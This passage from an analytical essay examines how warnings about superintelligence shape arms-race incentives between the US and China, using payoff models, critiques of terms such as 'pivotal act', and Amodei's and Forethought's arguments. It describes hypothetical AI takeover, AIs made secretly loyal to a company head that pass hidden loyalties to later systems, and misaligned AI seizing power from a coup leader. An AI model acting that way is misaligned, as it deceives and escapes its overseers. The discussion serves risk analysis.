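A simpler calculation shows why the same person might refuse to start a race but agree to join one. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let a safe win be worth 1, a mutual pause s, and a catastrophe −C. If a state races alone, it will certainly finish first, but with probability p it causes a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) − pC, which is better than a mutual pause only if

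p < (1 − s) / (1 + C).

Suppose that a mutual pause is worth half as much as a safe win, so s = 0.5. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a win is good (C = 1), the state should race alone whenever it thinks the risk is below 25%. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, it should race only when the risk is below about 4.5%. So as long as the other side is really pausing, making people take the catastrophe more seriously makes restraint the better choice at much lower levels of risk. A 10% risk is not negligible, but at C = 1 it would not stop a state from racing, so Katzke and Futerman are too quick to say that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to make both states prefer restraint.

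Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. The loser gets nothing (W = 1), and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if only the rival races and 20% if both do, because competition makes both more careless. A state that stays out can expect −0.15C. If it joins, the race has an 80% chance of ending safely, and the state wins half the time when it does, so it can expect 0.4 − 0.2C. Joining is the better choice if C is below 8.

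A state that thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a win is good should join this race, but it would never start one. At a risk of 15%, racing alone beats a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as a win is good.

If joining the race adds no risk, fear of catastrophe gives a government no reason to stay out. With the same probability p of catastrophe either way, staying out is worth −pC and joining is worth (1 − p)/2 − pC. Joining is better by (1 − p)/2, which is positive whenever p is below 1 and doesn't depend on C. The government would therefore still race even if an advocate convinced it that a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than it had thought.

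Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this point into a full model. A leader deploys AGI at a cost of I, the AGI is worth V, and the probability that it is aligned is π. The follower keeps a share S of the value. If alignment fails, both lose D:

- leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

When a state compares the two, the terms containing D cancel, so it should deploy first once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The state then deploys first once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but if D is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only once AGI is worth more than 3.75. If D is 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25, while the first stays at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe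 gets worse.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, whereas one that doesn't build AGI has no such assurance if its rival builds a misaligned one. Tan therefore expects even "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, to fail as deterrents. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes much the same argument for policy readers.

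This is probably the most serious objection to relying on fear of a shared disaster, but it depends on the strong assumption that somebody will finish the race. Tan compares being first with being second and leaves out the possibility that both stop. As Tan explains, a model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND covers the period before a race begins, and its result is more hopeful. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. It therefore matters whether the race has started. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although many Americans already talk as if it were. An advocate who calls the situation a suicide race risks confirming the belief that a race is under way, and that belief makes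 Tan's model apply.

### "Better us than them"

Tegmark has described people in AI safety who argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it. Some who make this argument think their side would use superintelligence better, as when supporters of the entente prefer a world led by democracies to one led by the Chinese Communist Party. Others think their side would build it more safely.

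The loss-of-control message answers the argument about values well, because the builder's values make little difference if nobody will control the system. When a reader suggested that Amodei might consider permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction, Tegmark replied that even then it would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for preventing loss of control, and that both countries could go on deterring each other as they do today. This answer works if the listener has given up hope of control, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks that loss of control is a 10% risk and that a rival's victory means certain tyranny.

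The safety argument for racing is harder to deal with, because it gets stronger the more a government fears a catastrophe. Tan calculates a "saviour premium" for a state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. Suppose a government gives itself an 80% chance of building an aligned AGI and its rival 70%, and that deployment costs 1. If D is more than 10, the government should deploy first even if AGI is worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying one less likely to be aligned.

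Both sides can believe this at once, but they can't both be right. By rushing, they may also lose the safety margin that each thought would make it the better choice. But an advocate who only raises the listener's estimate of D makes this argument more persuasive. Evidence that the listener's own methods would fail too weakens the argument, because it shrinks the difference from 80% versus 70% to, say, 3% versus 2%.

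Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", an objection that doesn't depend on anyone being safer. The think tank pointed to an Alibaba plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Its objection assumes that China could use what it built. Listeners who accepted that no one could control superintelligence would expect China to get a disaster instead, but they would fear suffering it too. Being told that China can't win either would give them little comfort unless someone could also stop China from trying.

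### Half-persuaded listeners

Advocates can try to convince a listener that a catastrophe is more likely or that it would be worse, but these have different effects once a rival is racing. In the example where joining adds no risk, the benefit of joining is (1 − p)/2, which depends on the probability of catastrophe, p, but not on its severity. The benefit is 0.425 at p = 0.15 but only 0.01 at p = 0.98, where even a small cost of competing would wipe it out. Warning that nobody would control a superintelligence therefore has an advantage over warning that a catastrophe would be terrible, because it makes the prize less valuable. It has this effect only if the listener thinks loss of control is close to certain, even for his own engineers and inside the laboratory. If he expects some useful months before he loses control, he will count those as a prize.

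Few officials are likely to be that certain. Many more may end up in the middle row of the table, where a state pauses if its rival does and races if its rival does. A warning can raise C for them without changing their decision. The more worried they are, the less they need to trust the rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equally capable states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a government that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. At C = 5, it needs only about 20% confidence. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that more fear allows for weaker verification, but it also means that mild concern requires a degree of trust that Washington and Beijing rarely have in each other.

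Each government also has to know that the other is persuaded. Suppose that American and Chinese leaders both privately put C at 5, but each thinks the other has dismissed the subject as science fiction. Each will expect the other to race, so both will race even though they agree about the danger. A confidential briefing in one capital does nothing to correct this misunderstanding. A public warning may do more, because the other government can see it and who endorses it, as long as it doesn't look like a trick to slow a competitor down.

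Words alone can't fully solve the problem, because a government that planned to race would have good reason to say it was worried. Some recent proposals therefore combine the warning with verification. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports one from July 2026 that asks the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would scale up gradually, perhaps over a decade instead of one year. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work fairly easily, because the project would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* expected that to happen within about ten years, and thought governments would eventually have to confiscate powerful home computers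 to enforce a ban.

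## Words that suggest a prize, and the words proposed instead

Several phrases that make superintelligence sound worth racing for came from people who were worried about it. Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage", and Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act". Others, such as "winning the race", came from companies and governments, and advocates adopted them to argue against racing. An official who comes across these phrases in a briefing is unlikely to know who first used them or why.

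### Decisive strategic advantage and world domination

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz's essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Here "it" could be the AI as well as a country, since the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* refers only to "an agent".

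In a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Kokotajlo wrote that an AI takeover could resemble a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, and "when the dust settles, somehow the AGI is in charge". But the thread's main historical examples had human winners. One reader mentioned the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and Incas, and suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. Others had doubts, because the Spaniards had disease and local rebels on their side, and the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing to the Germans. A defence official who hears "strategic advantage" will probably think of conquests like these, not of an AI adviser that ends up in charge.

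"World domination" is blunter, but it may be a weaker advertisement. Mateusz notes that people who favour racing typically avoid Bostrom's term. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of "decisive economic and military advantage". A minister can use those phrases in a budget request. But some leaders speak more openly. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that view had become commonplace in national capitals.

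### Pivotal act

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The usual example is a group that builds a safe AGI and uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, perhaps by destroying their chips. The same post suggests that most people learned the term from context without reading the definition. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take the term to mean a plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". An outsider could easily conclude that whoever gets AGI first will be able to disarm everyone else.

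In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the idea behind the name, that an AGI developer should plan to shut down its competitors by force. He argued that such a company would have to hire people comfortable with hostility towards the rest of the world. When some of them left, other companies would learn of the plan and have reason to fear for their own property, which would make them hurry. Critch also thought the plan was unnecessary, because a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He accepted that humanity might need emergency means of disabling runaway AI, but he didn't want AGI developers to plan them.

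In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch instead asks how humanity could change course through "multiple acts across multiple persons and institutions". This removes the prize from the plan itself, because no single group gets the power to shut down the rest. Changing only the words would achieve much less, since a developer could still plan to destroy its competitors' hardware and call that a pivotal process.

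### Superweapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the word "superweapon" to AI and distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. With a "strategic monopoly" on power, it could overturn the nuclear balance and subject its rivals to its will. The paper suggests a state might do this by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.

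They present these possibilities as dangers, but a defence ministry could use the same list to plan its research. The word also suggests that somebody aims the weapon. An AI that nobody controls is not a weapon in that sense, though a missile defence it designed before escaping might be.

### Winning the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. After the release of ChatGPT, Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in US policy circles as a reason to hurry, together with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

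Donald Trump's administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed what counts as winning. Some of his advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". If an advocate tells an official like Sacks that no one wins the race to superintelligence, he can agree and carry on, because he is thinking about market share, and someone can win the largest share of chip sales. China's government may not be racing to superintelligence either. According to Transformer, its AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, although its latest five-year plan speaks cautiously of exploring paths to general AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* complains that people hear transhumanists, who hope to transform humanity through technology, talk about an AI race and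 then repeat the phrase without asking what it assumes.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat the story of a race as a risk separate from any actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, so they look for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because governments that believe in it may make it real. Transformer reports one small piece of evidence that the language affects the other side. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

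### Uncontrollable, no one wins, tool AI

"Uncontrollable" describes what would go wrong without mentioning what anybody might gain. But an ambitious engineer can hear it as "nobody has controlled it yet", and a few people seem to like the idea of uncontrollable AI. *The Hopium Wars* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable" in a passage about people who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. A longer phrase, such as "its own builders could not correct it or switch it off", is harder to admire and specifies what the builders could not do.

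"No one wins" is a direct reply to talk of winning, but some similar slogans still name a winner. Tegmark writes that in an AGI race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines", and two Carnegie Endowment scholars, quoted by Transformer, tell officials that "Artificial intelligence is winning". A listener who thinks of AI as his own country's product may not realize that either line describes a defeat. "No one wins" avoids this problem, but it still brings a race to mind, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider risky.

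Some writers keep the idea of leadership but change what counts as leading. Chatham House (2023) suggests judging countries partly by the openness and transparency of their institutions, and an article in Lawfare proposes American leadership that does not rest on brute capability alone. This language avoids advertising superintelligence but contains no warning about it.

"Tool AI" gives officials another goal to pursue. Tegmark defines it as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples include medical research, self-driving cars that reduce road deaths, and improved clean energy technology. Each government would set safety standards for these tools, as it does for drugs and aircraft, with little or no regulation of the low-risk ones. Tegmark claims that tool AI would make the United States and China richer by a much larger factor than either could gain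 by increasing its share of world dominance to 100%.

The definition of tool AI depends on whether people can control a system rather than on how capable it is, so a company that trusts its own methods can call its AGI a tool. Tegmark also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their technology. If so, many of the drones and cyberweapons that states might race to acquire are tools as well. Unlike a better drone, a cancer drug can help patients everywhere, whoever discovers it, so no one needs to race for it.

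### Three sentences rewritten

Suppose an advocate's draft contains the sentence "The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it may not be ours." Most readers in government would take this as an argument for a crash programme. The advocate could instead write, "Any country that builds superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it, and every other country will suffer too." This removes the reason to be first, but it replaces a claim that many officials already half believe with one they may doubt. The new wording also no longer explains why anyone is racing, and it leaves out the possibility that the builder will have some useful months before losing control.

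Another draft warns that "AI could become a superweapon that shuts down a nation's power grid overnight." A revision might read, "An AI system could shut down a nation's power grid without anyone ordering it to, and its developers might be unable to stop it." This no longer makes AI sound like a weapon worth acquiring. But it omits a deliberate attack by an enemy, which grid operators may have good reason to worry about first. It also still reveals the capability, since a reader who learns that an AI could do this unprompted can infer that someone might try to make it do so.

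The third example is "We must win the race to safe AGI", which could become "AI that people control can give us better medicines and safer roads, and nobody needs to build AGI to get them." The new wording replaces one enormous prize with several modest ones, but it doesn't address what happens if China builds AGI anyway. It also relies on Tegmark's judgement that AGI would not, for now, add much to what tools can do, so an advocate who privately expects AGI to cure most diseases could not honestly write it.

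### A prize with a condition attached

Neither Tegmark nor the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a permanent ban on AGI. Tegmark compares AGI to a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has not yet approved, and says that if companies work out how to control it, "they can make great profits from it". He wants the prospect of profit to pay for safety research. The comparison also shows how the prize could remain under a ban. Investors fund unapproved drugs because approval would be so profitable, and an AGI company could raise money on the same basis. It could then use the pause to collect chips and researchers so that it would be first when the ban ended.

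How much this matters probably depends on how demanding the condition is. Tegmark wants quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. The 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assumed for a winner that raced is 150,000 times the annual limit he gives for a reactor. A company that had to reduce its risk that much could offer investors only a distant and doubtful payoff. If the condition is only that scientists agree, an optimistic founder can imagine meeting it next year.

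An advocate could remove the condition and call for a permanent ban. But some supporters of a prohibition would welcome a safe superintelligence, and they couldn't sign that call without misrepresenting their views.

### Naming the prize in order to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues see no need to hide the prize. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they use this to argue that rivals will not let anyone try for it. Their argument has four steps:

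1. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state.
2. A state that keeps control of a highly capable AI threatens its rivals' survival.
3. In both cases, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project, whether by covertly degrading its training runs or by attacking its data centres.
4. Each state can foresee this, so none dares to make an outright bid for a monopoly.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens there.

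This argument can persuade an official who is sure his own engineers would keep control, the kind of listener who is hardest to persuade with the loss-of-control message. It also depends on the claim about AI's power, because nobody would risk a war over a rival's slightly better software.

Openness is risky, though, because a reader who accepts the first two steps but doubts that sabotage would work sees a strategic monopoly and nothing to stop him from seeking it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two historical cases to show how far fear of a rival's breakthrough can push people. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and both the Soviet Union and China built large arsenals. An ambitious government could reasonably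 conclude that its own rivals would hesitate too.

Officials had also heard a different message from two of the paper's three authors. In January 2025, about six weeks before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, as Transformer recounts. The paper also advises states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own advanced chips. A busy reader could conclude from the advertisement, the commission's proposal and the paper that AI is something to win, though none of this refutes the case for deterrence.

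### When leaving out the power claim misleads

Nobody can put everything into a warning, and leaving something out is not dishonest in itself. It becomes misleading when the speaker thinks the omitted point would change the listener's decision and leaves it out for that reason. Suppose a minister asks why companies are spending so much on something that could kill their own staff. An advocate who answers that they are simply reckless, while privately thinking that a controlled superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, has given the minister a false picture. Telling him that no one can win, while privately giving the builder a 30% chance of keeping control, is worse, because the advocate is then asserting something he doesn't believe. (MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, makes candour a rule for its own warnings.)

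To make a warning about loss of control alarming, an advocate also has to say that the system could do enormous harm and resist correction. The warning doesn't need the separate, stronger claim that the system could let its owner dominate the world. The Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because it might require the holder to be safe from every existing or future attack.

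Mateusz argues that an AI might be able to overthrow or badly destabilize civilization without being able to reliably change the world order in one country's favour. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it failed to get the political results it wanted. Even the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have kept the modern world away with Stone Age technology, although Mateusz accepts that the comparison is imperfect because industrialized countries have little to gain there. If he is right about AI, an advocate can be open about its power and still deny that there is a prize. People already think about escaped pathogens this way. They know a virus can kill millions, and nobody thinks the country whose laboratory released it has won anything, although some governments did build biological weapons.

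An advocate who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about strategic monopoly can't honestly use that wording. He has to admit, at least when asked, that a state that kept control of its AI might dominate the rest, and then argue that the state would not keep it.

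## Warnings about the people who would hold the power

An advocate who admits that somebody might keep control of an advanced AI has to say what that person would do with it. Some of the worst possibilities, such as a permanent dictatorship, depend on control succeeding, because a dictator can't use an AI that ignores him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe an "AGI alignment dilemma" in *Misalignment or misuse?*: a misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, while an AGI aligned in the narrow sense of trying to do what its designers or users want would let those people dominate everyone else. Limiting a warning to misaligned AI makes the claim that "no one wins" easier to defend, but it leaves out what people might do with an AI they control.

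Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that with luck we could avoid both loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and that some approaches to alignment could in principle reduce one risk without raising the other. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. An engineer who responds to a warning about loss of control by making AI more obedient may shift the danger from the AI to whoever gives it orders.

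### AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs accomplices, and soldiers in established democracies rarely agree to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organization, describes three ways in which AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this obstacle:

- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces soldiers or civil servants with AI that obeys him alone. This could begin without a plot. An army in a hurry might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and never settle which comes first.
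- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company orders his AI workers to make the next generation covertly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of them are running military equipment.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials keep the best systems for themselves. They could use them to hack the army's robots, build a private force of drones, or plan a more traditional coup.

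One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. In 2030 a Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralized American project to develop superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him and has them hide a loyalty to him in every later system, including those that control the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. The president loses power even though the United States has the leading project and Reeves, who built the AI, keeps control of it.

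Forethought does not play down the power at stake. Its report describes AI systems that could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today, and suggests that a coup in the leading country might eventually give its leaders control of every other country. It also explains which routes to a coup would be hard to detect. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, since the report could draw an ambitious official's attention to weaknesses they could exploit.

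Forethought hopes to limit this danger by acting early. Many potential coup leaders are probably opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they found they could, so safeguards could keep most of them from ever being tempted. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. It also argues that even powerful leaders have an interest in such rules "behind the veil of ignorance", meaning before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is a good argument for a senator or a general, but a weaker one for the head of the leading AI company, who already has a fairly good idea of who will be in that position.

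The report also says that the risk of coups doesn't depend on whether alignment works. Somebody might stage a coup with AI that only seems loyal, rule for a while, and then lose power to the AI. "No one wins" would be true in the end, but the coup would still have harmed the people who lived through it. The two warnings can reinforce each other, because a general who suspects that his robots would turn on him has a reason not to rely on them.

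Warnings about who would hold the power and warnings about loss of control can also recommend opposite policies. Forethought wants governments to avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary, although it accepts that centralizing could reduce racing and improve security. To distribute power, it suggests supporting frontier AI development in several countries. Somebody who mainly fears loss of control would see this as adding developers who could lose control of their systems.

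### A dictator as the lesser evil

One of the report's authors announced it in a LessWrong post with the same title. *AI-enabled coups* calls the risk comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected. It suggests that if the world won't slow down for fear of misaligned AI, perhaps because the evidence for misalignment is weak, fear of coups might be more convincing. One commenter thought this argument would be easy to pitch to governments. Another suspected that opponents of a pause mostly doubt that AI will become so capable, whether or not it is aligned. If so, a warning about coups won't persuade them either, because it also assumes that AI will become that capable.

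The author had also written that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the case for working to prevent coups would be strong because so few people do. A reader replied in the comments that this premise could imply nearly the reverse. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the first would prevent the second, then anyone who thinks an AI takeover is more than 10% likely might prefer the human takeover.

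Whether this works depends on which outcome the dictator replaces. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the chance of a human takeover is 10%, and the chance of neither is 60%. Now suppose the chance of a human takeover rises by 9 percentage points. If those points come proportionally from the other two outcomes, an AI takeover becomes 3 points less likely, and the expected loss falls by 2.1% of the future's value. If all 9 points come from the outcome with no takeover, the expected loss rises by 0.9%. The expected loss stays the same if a tenth of the points come from an AI takeover.

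Another participant in the discussion thought that most successful coups would replace a good outcome rather than an AI takeover. Somebody staging a coup has to trust his AI and can't easily use people to watch it, since most people oppose him. This makes it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. If the AI puts him in power instead, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. But a misaligned AI might also keep a human leader for as long as he was convenient, in which case the coup wouldn't have prevented an AI takeover.

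The author suspects that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover, in which case there would be no reason to make the calculation. But the exchange shows a danger in warning only about loss of control, since a listener who fears nothing else could come to see a dictator as a safety measure.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks the actors most likely to abuse powerful AI and puts the Chinese Communist Party first. The essay came out in January 2026 and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), runs to 38 pages. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027. If one state's armed forces owned it and nobody else had anything comparable, he thinks a war would be like one "between humans and mice". His argument for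 a democratic lead is roughly this:

1. Autocrats need people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove that limit.
2. Only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against AI-run drones, cyberattacks and propaganda.
3. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead.
4. China is second only to the United States in AI, is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
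5. If the democracies stopped, nobody could make the autocracies stop too.

He concludes that democracies should stay ahead, mainly by refusing to sell China advanced chips or the tools to make them. China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and he wants democracies to use that time to build AI more carefully. In September 2026 he publicly called on the industry to slow down. His argument isn't wrong just because it suits his business, but Anthropic does supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

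His list ranks democracies second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He worries that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he wants to forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. His argument for a lead therefore includes part of Forethought's warning.

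Amodei treats terrorism separately. By mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. A warning about bioterrorism also assumes that somebody controls the AI, but it describes much less that a government would want. Amodei writes that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks, and he thinks this may be one narrow area where the world could agree on restraint.

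Amodei also takes loss of control seriously, calling misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability". But he rejects the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good. Someone who believes this can't honestly tell a minister that no one wins. Amodei instead calls AI "a glittering prize" and says this is why it is so hard to restrain.

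The usual reply is that openly seeking the lead invites the race that its supporters fear, as Tegmark told supporters of the entente. Amodei's text partly supports this. If only powerful AI can protect a country from powerful AI, Beijing needs it as much as Washington does. He also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who reads this has reason to think that his government's survival may depend on not falling behind.

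Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner's similar plan, in which the United States would build up a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes Washington would want to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. Amodei's buffer also depends on somebody choosing to use it, and it may be shrinking. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington isn't consistently racing, but it would worry Amodei.

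### How the probabilities divide people

Much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think a builder is to keep control. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a controlled superintelligence ends up serving an authoritarian ruler. Authoritarian control is then the likelier disaster for anyone who gives the builder more than about a 77% chance of keeping control. Someone who puts that chance at 90% would estimate a 27% risk of authoritarian control and a 10% risk of losing control, and will think that "no one wins" is false. If they put it at only 10%, the risk of authoritarian control falls to 3% and the risk of losing control rises to 90%, so they will think the phrase leaves out very little.

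They may also disagree about slowing down. The table uses made-up numbers for someone fairly optimistic about control. Rushing gives the builder an 80% chance of keeping control, and taking more care raises this to 90%. A controlled system has a 30% chance of serving an authoritarian ruler if a democracy leads, and a 50% chance if the democracy falls behind.

| Choice | Loss of control | Authoritarian control | Either disaster |
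|---|---|---|---|
| Rush and stay ahead | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Slow down and stay ahead | 10% | 27% | 37% |
| Slow down and fall behind | 10% | 45% | 55% |

This is the tension Amodei describes between building carefully and staying ahead of autocracies, and it explains why he cares so much about chips. The buffer is supposed to make the middle row possible. A pessimist might think that rushing leaves only a 20% chance of keeping control and that care raises it to 60%. For him, rushing leads to one disaster or the other 86% of the time, while slowing down and falling behind does so 70% of the time, so he should slow down even if it means losing the lead.

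These totals count both disasters as equally bad. Many people would consider extinction worse because it is final, whereas a dictatorship might fall one day. Amodei and Forethought both fear, however, that AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely. Other people consider dictatorship worse. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials who think like this could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

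The two fears also conflict over sharing safety research. Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions to alignment with each other, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control. But if alignment makes misuse easier, as two of the three authors argue in *Misalignment or misuse?*, sharing these solutions could also help the rival's ruler keep a superintelligence obedient to him. Someone who mostly fears a Chinese victory might therefore not want to share them.

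### Both warnings in one message

A writer can warn of both risks. Amodei asks his readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser facing the country of geniuses. He worries first about the country's own intentions, and later about what would happen if a dictator or a rogue company controlled it. But he also asks whether such an actor could gain "decisive or dominant power over the world", which might lead a real adviser to wonder whether his own president could do the same.

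A message to that adviser could put the danger closer to home:

> Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could correct or switch off an AI far more capable than they are. If our country built one and lost control of it, we would suffer along with everyone else. If we kept control, whoever gave it orders would no longer need soldiers and officials who can refuse, and that person might not be the president. We should not build such a system until we can rule out both dangers, and we should ask other governments to accept the same condition.

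An adviser can accept this warning whether he thinks the chance of keeping control is 10% or 90%, which isn't true of "no one wins". The warning still presents AI as a source of power, but over the adviser's own government rather than over its rivals. A president who pictures Dr Reeves has a selfish reason to want safeguards.

A leader who is warned about coups might draw the wrong lesson and make sure that he is the one giving the orders. A commenter on the LessWrong post described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the risk of coups by installing their allies in the AI companies, and perhaps by racing China even faster. The message would be safer if legislators, judges and generals received it too, since Forethought is counting on powerful people to keep each other in check.

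The message also leaves out what happens if China builds the system and keeps control of it. An advocate who shares Amodei's fears would have to add that a rival in that position could dominate the United States. Of all the claims about AI risk, this one makes the technology look most like a prize, and it weakens the request to wait.

The added sentence does less harm in a country that has no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. Another commenter on the same post argued that everyone "on the menu, rather than at the table", which includes at least everybody outside the leading country, should want to prevent an AI that obeys its owner and is capable of taking over the world. The government of a country outside the lead would suffer if humans lost control of the AI, and might also suffer under whoever kept control. Both warnings give it a reason to oppose the project, unless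 it is counting on an ally to win.

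## MIRI's turn from research to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about two decades looking for a way to build superintelligence safely, and now asks governments to stop anyone from building it. It has explained in unusual detail how it chooses its words. Its policy is to say in public what its staff believe in private, even when that puts people off. The resulting message is close to "no one wins", though MIRI arrived at it for its own reasons.

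### Why it changed course

MIRI now warns about smarter-than-human AI, but Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about such AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into alignment, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Soares, now its president, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

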